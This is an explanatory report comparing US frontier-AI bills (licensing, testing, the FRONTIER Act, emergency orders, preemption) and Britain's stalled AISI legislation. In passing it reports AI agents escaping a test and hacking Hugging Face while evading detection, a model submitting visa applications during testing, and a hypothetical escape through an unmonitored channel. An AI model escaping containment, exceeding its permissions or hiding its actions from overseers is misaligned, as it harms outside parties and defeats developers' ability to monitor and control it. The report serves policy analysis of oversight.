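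The most detailed response came in October, in the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023). The group strongly supported licensing but wanted the law to contain specific criteria for which models needed a license, and wanted the oversight body to adjust them. It suggested looking at "effective compute", which takes account of better algorithms. Suppose that developers learn to reach the same level of ability with a quarter of the computation. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would then be as capable as an older one trained with

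4 × (3 × 10^25) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

A threshold in effective compute would cover the new model, which a fixed threshold of 10^26 would miss. But someone has to estimate the factor of four, and developers know far more about their own algorithms than a regulator does.

To fill the gap on refusals, the group also wanted the licensing body to look at a developer's technical safeguards, information security and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as designing biological weapons or deceiving people. Models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as fraud detectors, would get a quick exemption. For damage above $100 million, the group proposed strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove the developer was careless.

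### The 2024 bill: a review office in the Commerce Department

In December 2024, a bipartisan group of senators led by Mitt Romney, which did not include Blumenthal or Hawley, introduced a bill that settled most of the questions above. The text of the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, under an official whom the president would appoint and the Senate confirm. It would have authorized $50 million for the office and given it a year to issue regulations.

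The office would have dealt only with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It would first design an evaluation, including a baseline of what people could do without the model. For example, if novices completed two of ten steps in making a toxin with books and a search engine, and six with a model's help, the four extra steps would be the added risk. A developer would run the evaluation before release and send the office the results. The office could then open a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days. If it found that the developer hadn't sufficiently reduced the risks to national security, it could prohibit the release, but it would have to explain why. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the secretary of commerce.

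The bill is more precise than the framework and in one way gentler, since a developer wouldn't have needed permission in advance. It didn't expressly forbid releasing a model during a review, although the secretary could set timelines by regulation. Without one, a developer could have published a model's weights the day after notifying the office, and a ban two months later would have been useless.

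The office's powers were also deliberately narrow. It could not have required the evaluation to cover anything outside the five listed risks, so it couldn't have demanded a test for deception as such. It would have studied unforeseen risks and reported them to Congress.

### The 2025 bill: compulsory testing in the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in Congress on September 29, 2025. FedScoop noted that President Trump was by then moving away from the previous administration's emphasis on AI safety. The bill would give the energy secretary 90 days to set up a program to test advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control, use as weapons by foreign adversaries, and "scheming", meaning an AI system's attempts to deceive the people in charge of it. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed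 it.

Developers would have to take part and, on request, give the department a model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release a covered system without complying. The department could therefore demand information and compel access, which neither Britain's institute nor the Commerce Department's testing center can do.

But the bill bans release only if the developer doesn't cooperate. If government testers found that a model could plan an attack on the power grid, they would give the developer a formal report and recommend ways to reduce the risk. A developer that had cooperated could still release the model. The 2023 license conditions had the same gap, but the senators seem to have intended it in this bill. They described the program as a way to give Congress evidence before it decided how to regulate. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent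 system of oversight, covering licensing requirements and, if necessary, a new agency. The secretary would also develop options, including nationalization, in case AI that surpassed humans in most domains seemed likely to arise.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, pointed out that it contained no new funding and no formal power to regulate developers. The post still called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme because of its penalties for withholding information, and expected it to grow into active regulation. That is plausible, since the bill requires the department to propose more regulation every year. The lack of money may be the bigger problem at first. The department would have to test the world's most advanced models, and guard any weights it had asked for, with whatever staff it could spare. It has long protected nuclear secrets, but the bill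 sets no security standard for its copies of the weights.

### How the three compare

| | 2023 framework | 2024 bill | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models, and models for high-risk uses | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are general-purpose or built for fields such as biology or hacking | Any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations |
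| Power to block release | A license, with no stated grounds for refusal | A ban if a review finds serious risks that the developer hasn't sufficiently reduced | A ban only if the developer fails to cooperate |
| Penalties | No amounts given | Up to $1 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a banned model | At least $1 million a day |
| Funding | Not specified | $50 million | No new money |

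Both bills would have excluded most facial recognition and, if outside estimates are right, GPT-4. They also kept Congress in control of the compute threshold. Under the 2024 bill, the commerce secretary could only recommend a new definition. Under the 2025 bill, the energy secretary can propose one by rule, but it takes effect only after Congress enacts a resolution approving it. This guards against an agency widening its own reach, but makes changes slower.

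Both bills define "deploying" a model as giving someone outside the company access to it, so neither bill's ban would stop a developer from using its own model internally. But the 2025 bill would require anyone who starts a training run above the threshold to take part in testing, even if the model stays inside the company. The 2024 office would have begun its review only when a developer wanted to release a model.

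The fines look alike and work very differently. One million dollars a day comes to

$1 million × 365 = $365 million a year,

which was the most that the 2024 bill's daily fine could cost a company for one continuing violation, and is the least that the 2025 bill's could. A developer that expected to earn $2 billion a year from a banned model might have paid the 2024 fine and carried on, so the threat of prison would have done most of the deterring.

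The framework never had legal force. The 2024 bill was introduced about two weeks before that Congress ended in January 2025, and it lapsed then. The Senate sent the 2025 bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's bill tracker, *S. 2938*, still showed no further action in June 2026. That bill will also lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, and newer bills, including the FRONTIER Act, now compete with it.

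## What would the 2026 bills in Congress create?

The most detailed of the 2026 bills, the FRONTIER Act, would create an under secretary in the Commerce Department to write rules for frontier developers. It would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a dangerous model. Other bills range from one that would only give the government's testing center a basis in law to one that would ban superintelligent AI. None had become law by early December 2026, and any that don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

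### The voluntary starting point

The United States has no federal regulator for frontier AI. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, developers can choose to give the government access to certain frontier models for 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had allowed 90 days, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee et al., 2026) reports that Trump called off a signing ceremony in May a few hours before it was due to start. He said the next morning that such an order "gets in the way" of staying ahead of China.

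Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's AI task force had also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. But a president can drop an order or deadline at any time.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. They argued the same day in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Congress had to decide whether the country would have a clear national framework. The draft ran to 269 pages and covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier AI, according to the consulting firm ML Strategies. It would have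 written the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, into law and given its director most of the work of regulating frontier developers.

The draft would also have preempted state AI laws for three years, meaning that federal law would have displaced them. This quickly became the main dispute. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

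On July 23 Obernolte introduced a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan was one of five original cosponsors of the bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The new bill was stricter than the draft in some ways. The sponsors cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and added a public register of the larger developers, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. They also removed every mention of CAISI.

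### Three sizes of developer

The text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model, and it must tell the government about serious incidents.
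- A large frontier developer has also, over the past three years, taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework and follow it, hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does, and register with the government.
- A very large frontier developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. An independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor with a government license, must continually assess whether its safety measures are good enough.

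A company has to meet both the revenue and spending tests to move up a tier. A start-up with no revenue could therefore spend $12 billion on a frontier model and stay in the lowest tier. If it used the model only internally, it wouldn't have to file a release report. It would still have to report incidents, and the government could still suspend the model.

The duties concern "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

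### What the rules would decide

The bill gives most of the rulemaking to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would use ordinary notice and comment. The main subjects are:

- minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which the under secretary must review every year;
- the licensing and oversight of IVOs, including conflicts of interest and minimum requirements for their assessments;
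- which changes to a model are big enough to require a new release report, and which changes to a framework a company must publicly justify;
- the form of reports, what companies may redact from them, and how state attorneys general can receive them;
- increases in the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending.

The first three sets of rules would be due within 180 days of enactment. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls this rulemaking authority "narrow". That fairly describes its subjects, since the under secretary couldn't require licenses for models or regulate harms such as discrimination. But the power over frameworks could be considerable. Frameworks must cover risk thresholds, the security of model weights, responses to incidents and decisions about whether to release a model or use it internally, and the under secretary could set demanding minimum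 standards for all of these.

It is less clear that the standards would bind anyone. According to the summary, frameworks must meet the under secretary's minimum standards. But the bill's fines apply to violations of the section on transparency and reporting, which sets its own requirements for a framework without mentioning the regulations. A developer could argue in court that it had violated the regulations but not the section that carries the penalty, though adding one sentence to the bill would fix this.

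A bigger flaw is that the under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Suppose better algorithms let a company train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The bill requires the under secretary to set thresholds that cover models with catastrophic risk, but this model would fall below the 10^26 threshold, which only Congress could lower. The 2024 and 2025 bills also left such changes to Congress, to keep an agency from widening its own reach.

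### Private verifiers

An IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods to the under secretary for approval. It would then have access to a developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. Its work would cover models that the developer used only internally.

The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private assessors, rather than paying CAISI to run the tests, because the tests don't exist yet. Researchers can learn a great deal by probing a model, but they can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. A few small organizations, such as METR and Apollo Research, do the strongest independent work with whatever access they can negotiate. Guaranteed access and paying customers would attract more money and talent. This is a good reason to invest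 in the science of testing, but it doesn't show that the investment has to be private, since Congress could also give a government laboratory guaranteed access and more money.

The IVO would judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If the assessor values a life at $13 million, close to the figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, the expected harm is

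0.01 × 10,000 × $13 million = $1.3 billion a year.

A model with expected benefits of $10 billion a year would pass easily. The bill doesn't prescribe this calculation, and an IVO could give much more weight to the worst outcomes. But the standard allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, and companies would have a strong incentive to estimate their models' benefits generously.

Developers would also hire their own IVOs, so an IVO known for being strict might lose customers. To limit this problem, the sponsors would require the under secretary to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue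 an IVO only for willful misconduct, so the pressure to be strict would have to come mostly from the fear of losing its license.

An IVO also couldn't make a developer do anything. If it recommended stronger safeguards, the developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or intended to do, and the IVO would give its opinion of the response a week later. The under secretary would see both and could order another assessment. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting the advice itself, so the government would have few options between a recommendation and an emergency order.

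The system would take a while to start, too. If the under secretary met the 180-day deadline and licensed the first IVO that same day, very large developers would have another year to hire one:

180 + 365 = 545 days, or about 18 months after enactment.

### Incident reports and fines

A developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

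- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the second of the four kinds of incident requires any harm, so the government could learn about near misses. But the bill doesn't define loss of control. When Anthropic's model submitted 20 visa applications during testing, the company could have argued either that it had lost control of the model or that it hadn't. The under secretary could issue regulations requiring more information in incident reports, but has no explicit power to add a fifth kind of incident.

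Normally every three months, large developers would also send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. The 2024 Senate bill would not have addressed such risks until a model's release.

Fines for breaking the reporting and assessment duties could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. The US attorney general or any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports could sue to collect them.

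### Emergency orders

The bill gives its strongest power to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". To do so, the secretary would need only to consult the under secretary. An order could apply to the whole model or only to part of its use, such as access by certain customers.

The process would have two steps. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, usually after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too close for that, the order could come first. It would last at most 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, so a model could be out of use for up to

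45 + 90 = 135 days

before the secretary had to renew the order on fresh findings. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it.

A company that ignored an order could owe up to $10 million a day for each violation. Over the 45 days of a provisional order, that comes to

$10 million × 45 = $450 million.

Anyone who willfully broke the order could also go to prison for up to 10 years, the same maximum as in the 2024 bill.

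The secretary's emergency power may be broader than its name suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of serious harm. Under a literal reading, the secretary could act against a model that might someday help a terrorist make a nerve agent, because that risk is present as soon as the model exists. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly, but until one did, a secretary could use the emergency power as a general power to stop models.

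The bill would also restrain the government. Emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The White House could no longer cite that risk to decide informally who gets a new model, as it reportedly did in the summer of 2026, though it might try to cite another reason, such as espionage. An order could do little about weights that a developer had already published, because it would bind only the developer and people who knowingly acted with the developer. A stranger who had downloaded a copy could keep using it.

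### An office in one definition

Soon after the bill appeared, critics pointed out that it contained little about the office that would do all this. The FRONTIER Act creates the under secretary in a single definition, as an official "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". No section establishes an office, authorizes money for one or lets it pay technical experts more than the usual government salary. The under secretary could collect fees from large developers, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them.

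The June draft had been much more generous, authorizing $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times CAISI's current budget, and including special hiring powers. It also built on an existing center, whereas an under secretary would have to start from nothing, with three major sets of rules due in 180 days. A 60-day comment period would leave 120 days to recruit staff, draft the rules and respond to the comments. If the rules were late, large developers would still have to publish their frameworks a year after enactment, but they would have no federal minimum to meet.

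The method of appointment is also odd. The president nominates the other under secretaries of commerce and the Senate confirms them, but the secretary would choose this one. The appointee would answer only to the secretary, and senators would have no chance to ask about the appointee's expertise or ties to the industry. This arrangement may be left over from the June draft, in which the secretary appointed CAISI's director, and it would be easy to fix. As introduced, the bill also gives large responsibilities to an office that might have almost no staff.

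### What would happen to state laws?

The July bill would bar states from imposing new catastrophic-risk obligations on AI developers for transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. A state couldn't require its own license for a frontier model either, because under the bill, licensing counts as auditing. States could still regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect children, set terms for their own purchases and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers.

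This clause is narrower than the preemption in the June draft, but it has no end date. Trahan's office said it is aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It is debatable whether the clause would apply to those laws, because it forbids "new" obligations and all three states acted before Congress did.

Supporters want a single standard because a developer sells the same model in every state, and conflicting rules on how to audit it would add cost without making it safer. Opponents fear that Congress will weaken existing protections, and the coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation asked senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. The July bill's timing supports their concern. Preemption would apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish a framework and longer before an IVO assessed them.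 If courts read the preemption clause as its sponsors intended, California would lose its disclosure rules months before the federal ones began.

### The November revisions

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revised bill addresses most of the problems above. It would establish an Office of AI Security with a Senate-confirmed head. The office could issue corrective orders without showing that a catastrophe was imminent. The government would assign evaluators to developers, so companies could not choose a lenient one. States could keep laws stronger than the federal standard.

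These changes bring the proposal much closer to a real regulator. But they don't alter H.R. 9925, which stays as Obernolte introduced it unless a committee or the House amends it.

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Jacobs's office, the bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more transparent. It would also provide civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, and Maloy said it would leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The three released a discussion draft of the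 full text on December 2, Targeted News Service reported.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The bill revives the licensing idea at the center of the 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework and makes clear, as the framework did not, that the license would be for release. Hashim and colleagues rank the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act as the strongest bills so far and consider the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an independent commission instead.

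### The two ends of the range

H.R. 9363, also from Obernolte, is the mildest of the 2026 bills. It would put CAISI into law and authorize funding for it, and the House Science Committee approved the bill on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The center would still depend on developers' cooperation.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, broadly meaning AI far more capable than people, and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the ban would cover systems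 that already exist. Unlike the other bills, this one would have Congress make the biggest decision itself, by prohibiting a technology. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would leave officials to judge one model at a time.

| Bill | Form of body | Scope of rulemaking | Power to stop a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Existing testing center, put into law | None | None | No preemption reported |
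| FRONTIER Act, July | Under secretary in the Commerce Department | Safety frameworks, IVOs, reports and higher thresholds | Temporary emergency orders by the secretary | Preempts three areas of frontier safety law |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, with a Senate-confirmed head | Evaluation of advanced models, with evaluators the government assigns | Can block dangerous models and order corrections | Keeps stronger state laws |
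| SAFE AI Act draft | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Evaluation of advanced models | Emergency authority | Keeps stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Evaluation and licensing | No release without approval | Keeps stronger state laws |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Congress sets the main bans itself | Ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced development | No preemption reported |

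### Prospects in the next Congress

A new Congress sits from January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce their bills again. They ran short of time in 2026, even though that summer's incidents had raised interest. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties were preparing a safety bill that they might introduce within days. But in early December, Trahan and the SAFE AI sponsors were still working on their texts.

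State law is likely to be the hardest issue. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators' September draft combined a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models with preemption of state AI laws. The June draft offered the same bargain, in which the industry would accept federal rules in exchange for relief from state ones. The newest bills would impose federal rules without preempting state law, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Leaving out preemption may also lose Republican votes. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 members to overcome a filibuster, so any new regulator would need some Republican support, and a single national standard has been one of Republicans' main reasons to want a federal law.

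Companies are also lobbying over the details. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now.

Of the proposals with real powers, one like the revised FRONTIER Act probably has the best chance of passing, because it grew out of a bipartisan bill and would require less of companies than a licensing law. H.R. 9363 would be even easier to pass, and Congress might settle for it. Casar's aim for the new Congress, a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), is narrower than his September bill. The president could veto any of these, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. Trump's June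 order rejected mandatory licensing, so he is unlikely to sign the MONITOR Act, even though Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what his administration already does.

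## Why does Britain's AI Security Institute still lack legal powers?

AISI has no legal powers because Parliament has never passed a law giving it any. The Labour Party promised binding rules for frontier developers before it won the July 2024 election. Its ministers then planned a bill, postponed it repeatedly and never introduced it. Two parliamentary committees called for new laws in autumn 2026, but by December the government was resisting compulsory testing, arguing that Britain might lose access to foreign models as a result.

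### What ministers promised

When ministers promised a law on AISI, they didn't always make clear what it would do. It could make the institute a statutory body that only Parliament could abolish, let the institute compel developers to submit models for testing, or let the institute or another body write binding rules.

In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman in opposition, said that a Labour government would replace the voluntary testing arrangements with a statutory code requiring companies to share their test results. The party's manifesto that June was broader and vaguer. It promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing; Rough, 2026), which could have meant anything from a duty to report incidents to a licensing system. The government made a similar commitment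 in July in the King's Speech, which sets out its planned laws, but it named no AI bill.

Kyle was more definite that November, when he was technology secretary. He told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within the next year, make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. The plan would have given AISI a legal existence and some power to compel testing, but no power to make rules. AISI could have enforced only what a company had agreed to, so an agreement to share major models before release would not have let it demand a model that the company kept for its own use.

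By early 2025 the government had also committed in writing to putting AISI on a statutory footing, which would establish it in law but would not by itself give it any powers.

The government planned to consult the public before introducing a bill, but repeatedly postponed the consultation. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June it reported that Kyle had dropped his plan for a short bill, which would have made companies hand over their models to AISI for testing, and now wanted a comprehensive one. The comprehensive bill would also have dealt with copyright, so a fairly simple testing power had to wait for the settlement of a much harder dispute between AI companies and musicians, writers and film-makers.

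Kyle wrote to Parliament in 2025 that the country should not ignore the possibility of danger from the models themselves, as well as from people who misused them. But ministers' answers in Parliament changed over the year. At first they still spoke of a coming consultation. By the end of the year, they usually replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, for example when a bank or hospital adopts one. This approach would not establish AISI in law or give it any power over developers.

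The draft law lapsed under Keir Starmer, then prime minister, without reaching Parliament. In July 2026 his successor, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department that had housed AISI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now works from the Cabinet Office, while an enlarged business department handles science and innovation. Burnham did not need an act of Parliament to make these changes because no act had established AISI.

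The government did gain one rulemaking power in this period. Rough noted that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content, and that they had not used the power by mid-October. The power belongs to ministers, so it adds nothing to AISI's authority. It would also be a doubtful basis for frontier regulation. Ministers might use it against a chatbot that produced illegal images, but if they used it to make a developer submit an unreleased model for hacking tests, the developer could argue in court that Parliament did not intend this use.

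### GovAI's proposal

In 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organization, proposed that Britain set up a flexible, principles-based regulator of frontier AI development. This is closer to rulemaking than anything ministers had promised. The proposal follows an approach that Schuett and colleagues, several of them GovAI researchers, had recommended for frontier AI in general. Under that approach, a regulator starts with broad principles and adds detailed rules as safety practices mature.

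If Parliament enacted the principle that developers must keep a model under their control while they train and test it, the regulator would first ask each developer how it planned to comply. One might cut its test computers off from the internet, and another might rely on software that monitors for suspicious behavior. If a model then escaped by passing messages through a channel that the software didn't monitor, the regulator could tell every developer to close such channels without another vote in Parliament.

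Because the proposal covers development, the regulator could act on accidents during testing, before a product launches. Britain also has long experience of this style of regulation, especially in finance. But very little frontier training takes place in Britain, so the regulator would have to use access to the British market as leverage over what companies do in California. That is a bigger demand than asking to test a finished model.

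### The summer's incidents

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to Narayan about the incident on September 4. In the letter, published by the House of Commons as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering statutory requirements.

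According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about AISI's later account, roughly 1,200 agents coordinated over five days, about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. If so, a law requiring developers to report incidents would not have produced an earlier warning, because OpenAI did not know there was anything to report. The law would also have had to require better containment or monitoring.

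On September 14 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). According to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026), the committee wanted a new oversight body to regulate the entire AI supply chain. Its remit would be much broader than a frontier regulator's, since the committee was also concerned with matters such as discrimination and privacy.

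Ministers avoided making a commitment. Two days after that report, a government spokesperson accepted that existing rules might not be enough as AI became more capable, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). On September 23, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

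Narayan was more sceptical at Labour's party conference, arguing that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quoted John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the legal position. Copyright law does not ban training. Developers can train on material they own or have licensed, though copyright owners can sue developers who copy their work without permission.

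Even if Narayan were right, that would not refute the case for testing. Copyright law might discourage a company from training a model in Britain, but most of the models that British people use come from abroad. Breese described how Getty Images sued Stability AI, an image-generator company, and then dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. Proposals directly targeting superintelligence, such as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, had not become law either.

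### Guardrails for growth

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry on October 13. It heard first from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety, then from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's notice, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour, two are Conservative and two are Liberal Democrat.

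A committee of MPs published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on November 18. The MPs praised AISI's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release or hear about incidents, or that a company will act when AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees. They found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations and do not come from the committee.

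| Gap | Example of the problem |
|---|---|
| Undefined harms and risk thresholds | Nobody has decided how much help with making a pathogen is too much |
| No statutory power to get access to models | A developer can refuse to let AISI test its new model |
| No independent verification of safety claims | A company can call its safeguards strong without letting anyone check |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | A model can escape during a test, before any official knows it exists |
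| No safety evidence required before release | A company can launch a model without showing that it has tested for dangers |
| No mandatory incident reporting | A company can keep quiet about a model that broke into an outside system |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | AISI can find a severe danger and then only give advice |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can recall a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them |
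| Weak liability and redress | A hospital that an AI agent has attacked may be unable to establish whom to sue |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | An engineer who reports a danger may lose their job |

The committee recommended closing these gaps with a bill that would give a regulator powers over the training, release and withdrawal of models. This goes well beyond putting AISI on a statutory footing. A power over training could cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. A power over release would amount to licensing if developers had to wait for the regulator to accept their safety evidence.

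Withdrawal is the most limited of these powers. A regulator could order a company to stop serving a model to British customers from its own servers, but this would do little about weights already published, as with an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. The MPs noted that Chinese developers in particular are releasing more and more open-weight models. For these models, a regulator would have to rely almost entirely on checks before release.

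The committee also thought that legislation on known risks would be insufficient, and suggested that Britain might need four further measures: a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is the most interesting of these for a fast-moving technology, because it would apply to dangers that no one had foreseen when Parliament passed the act. British employers already have a similar duty to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, and they can't excuse a dangerous machine by saying that no regulation mentioned it. Like any broad principle, though, a duty on AI developers would be less predictable than a list of rules.

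The report's title reflects an economic argument. The committee cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion to output each year and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. This is plausible, but the figures estimate what AI might contribute, not how much of that depends on regulation. The committee also conceded that most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law.

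### The government's alternative

The government's own measures have mostly aimed to help Britain withstand attacks. On October 12 it announced that two pilots using frontier AI had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government computer systems, and that it would expand the work. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office said the government would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it, including ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. It said the government would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services.

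This consultation could lead to useful rules, but the bill regulates a different group of companies. It would strengthen cybersecurity requirements for services such as hospitals and power companies, for data centers, and for firms that manage other organizations' computers. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to report the attack, but the agent's developer would not unless ministers or Parliament added that duty.

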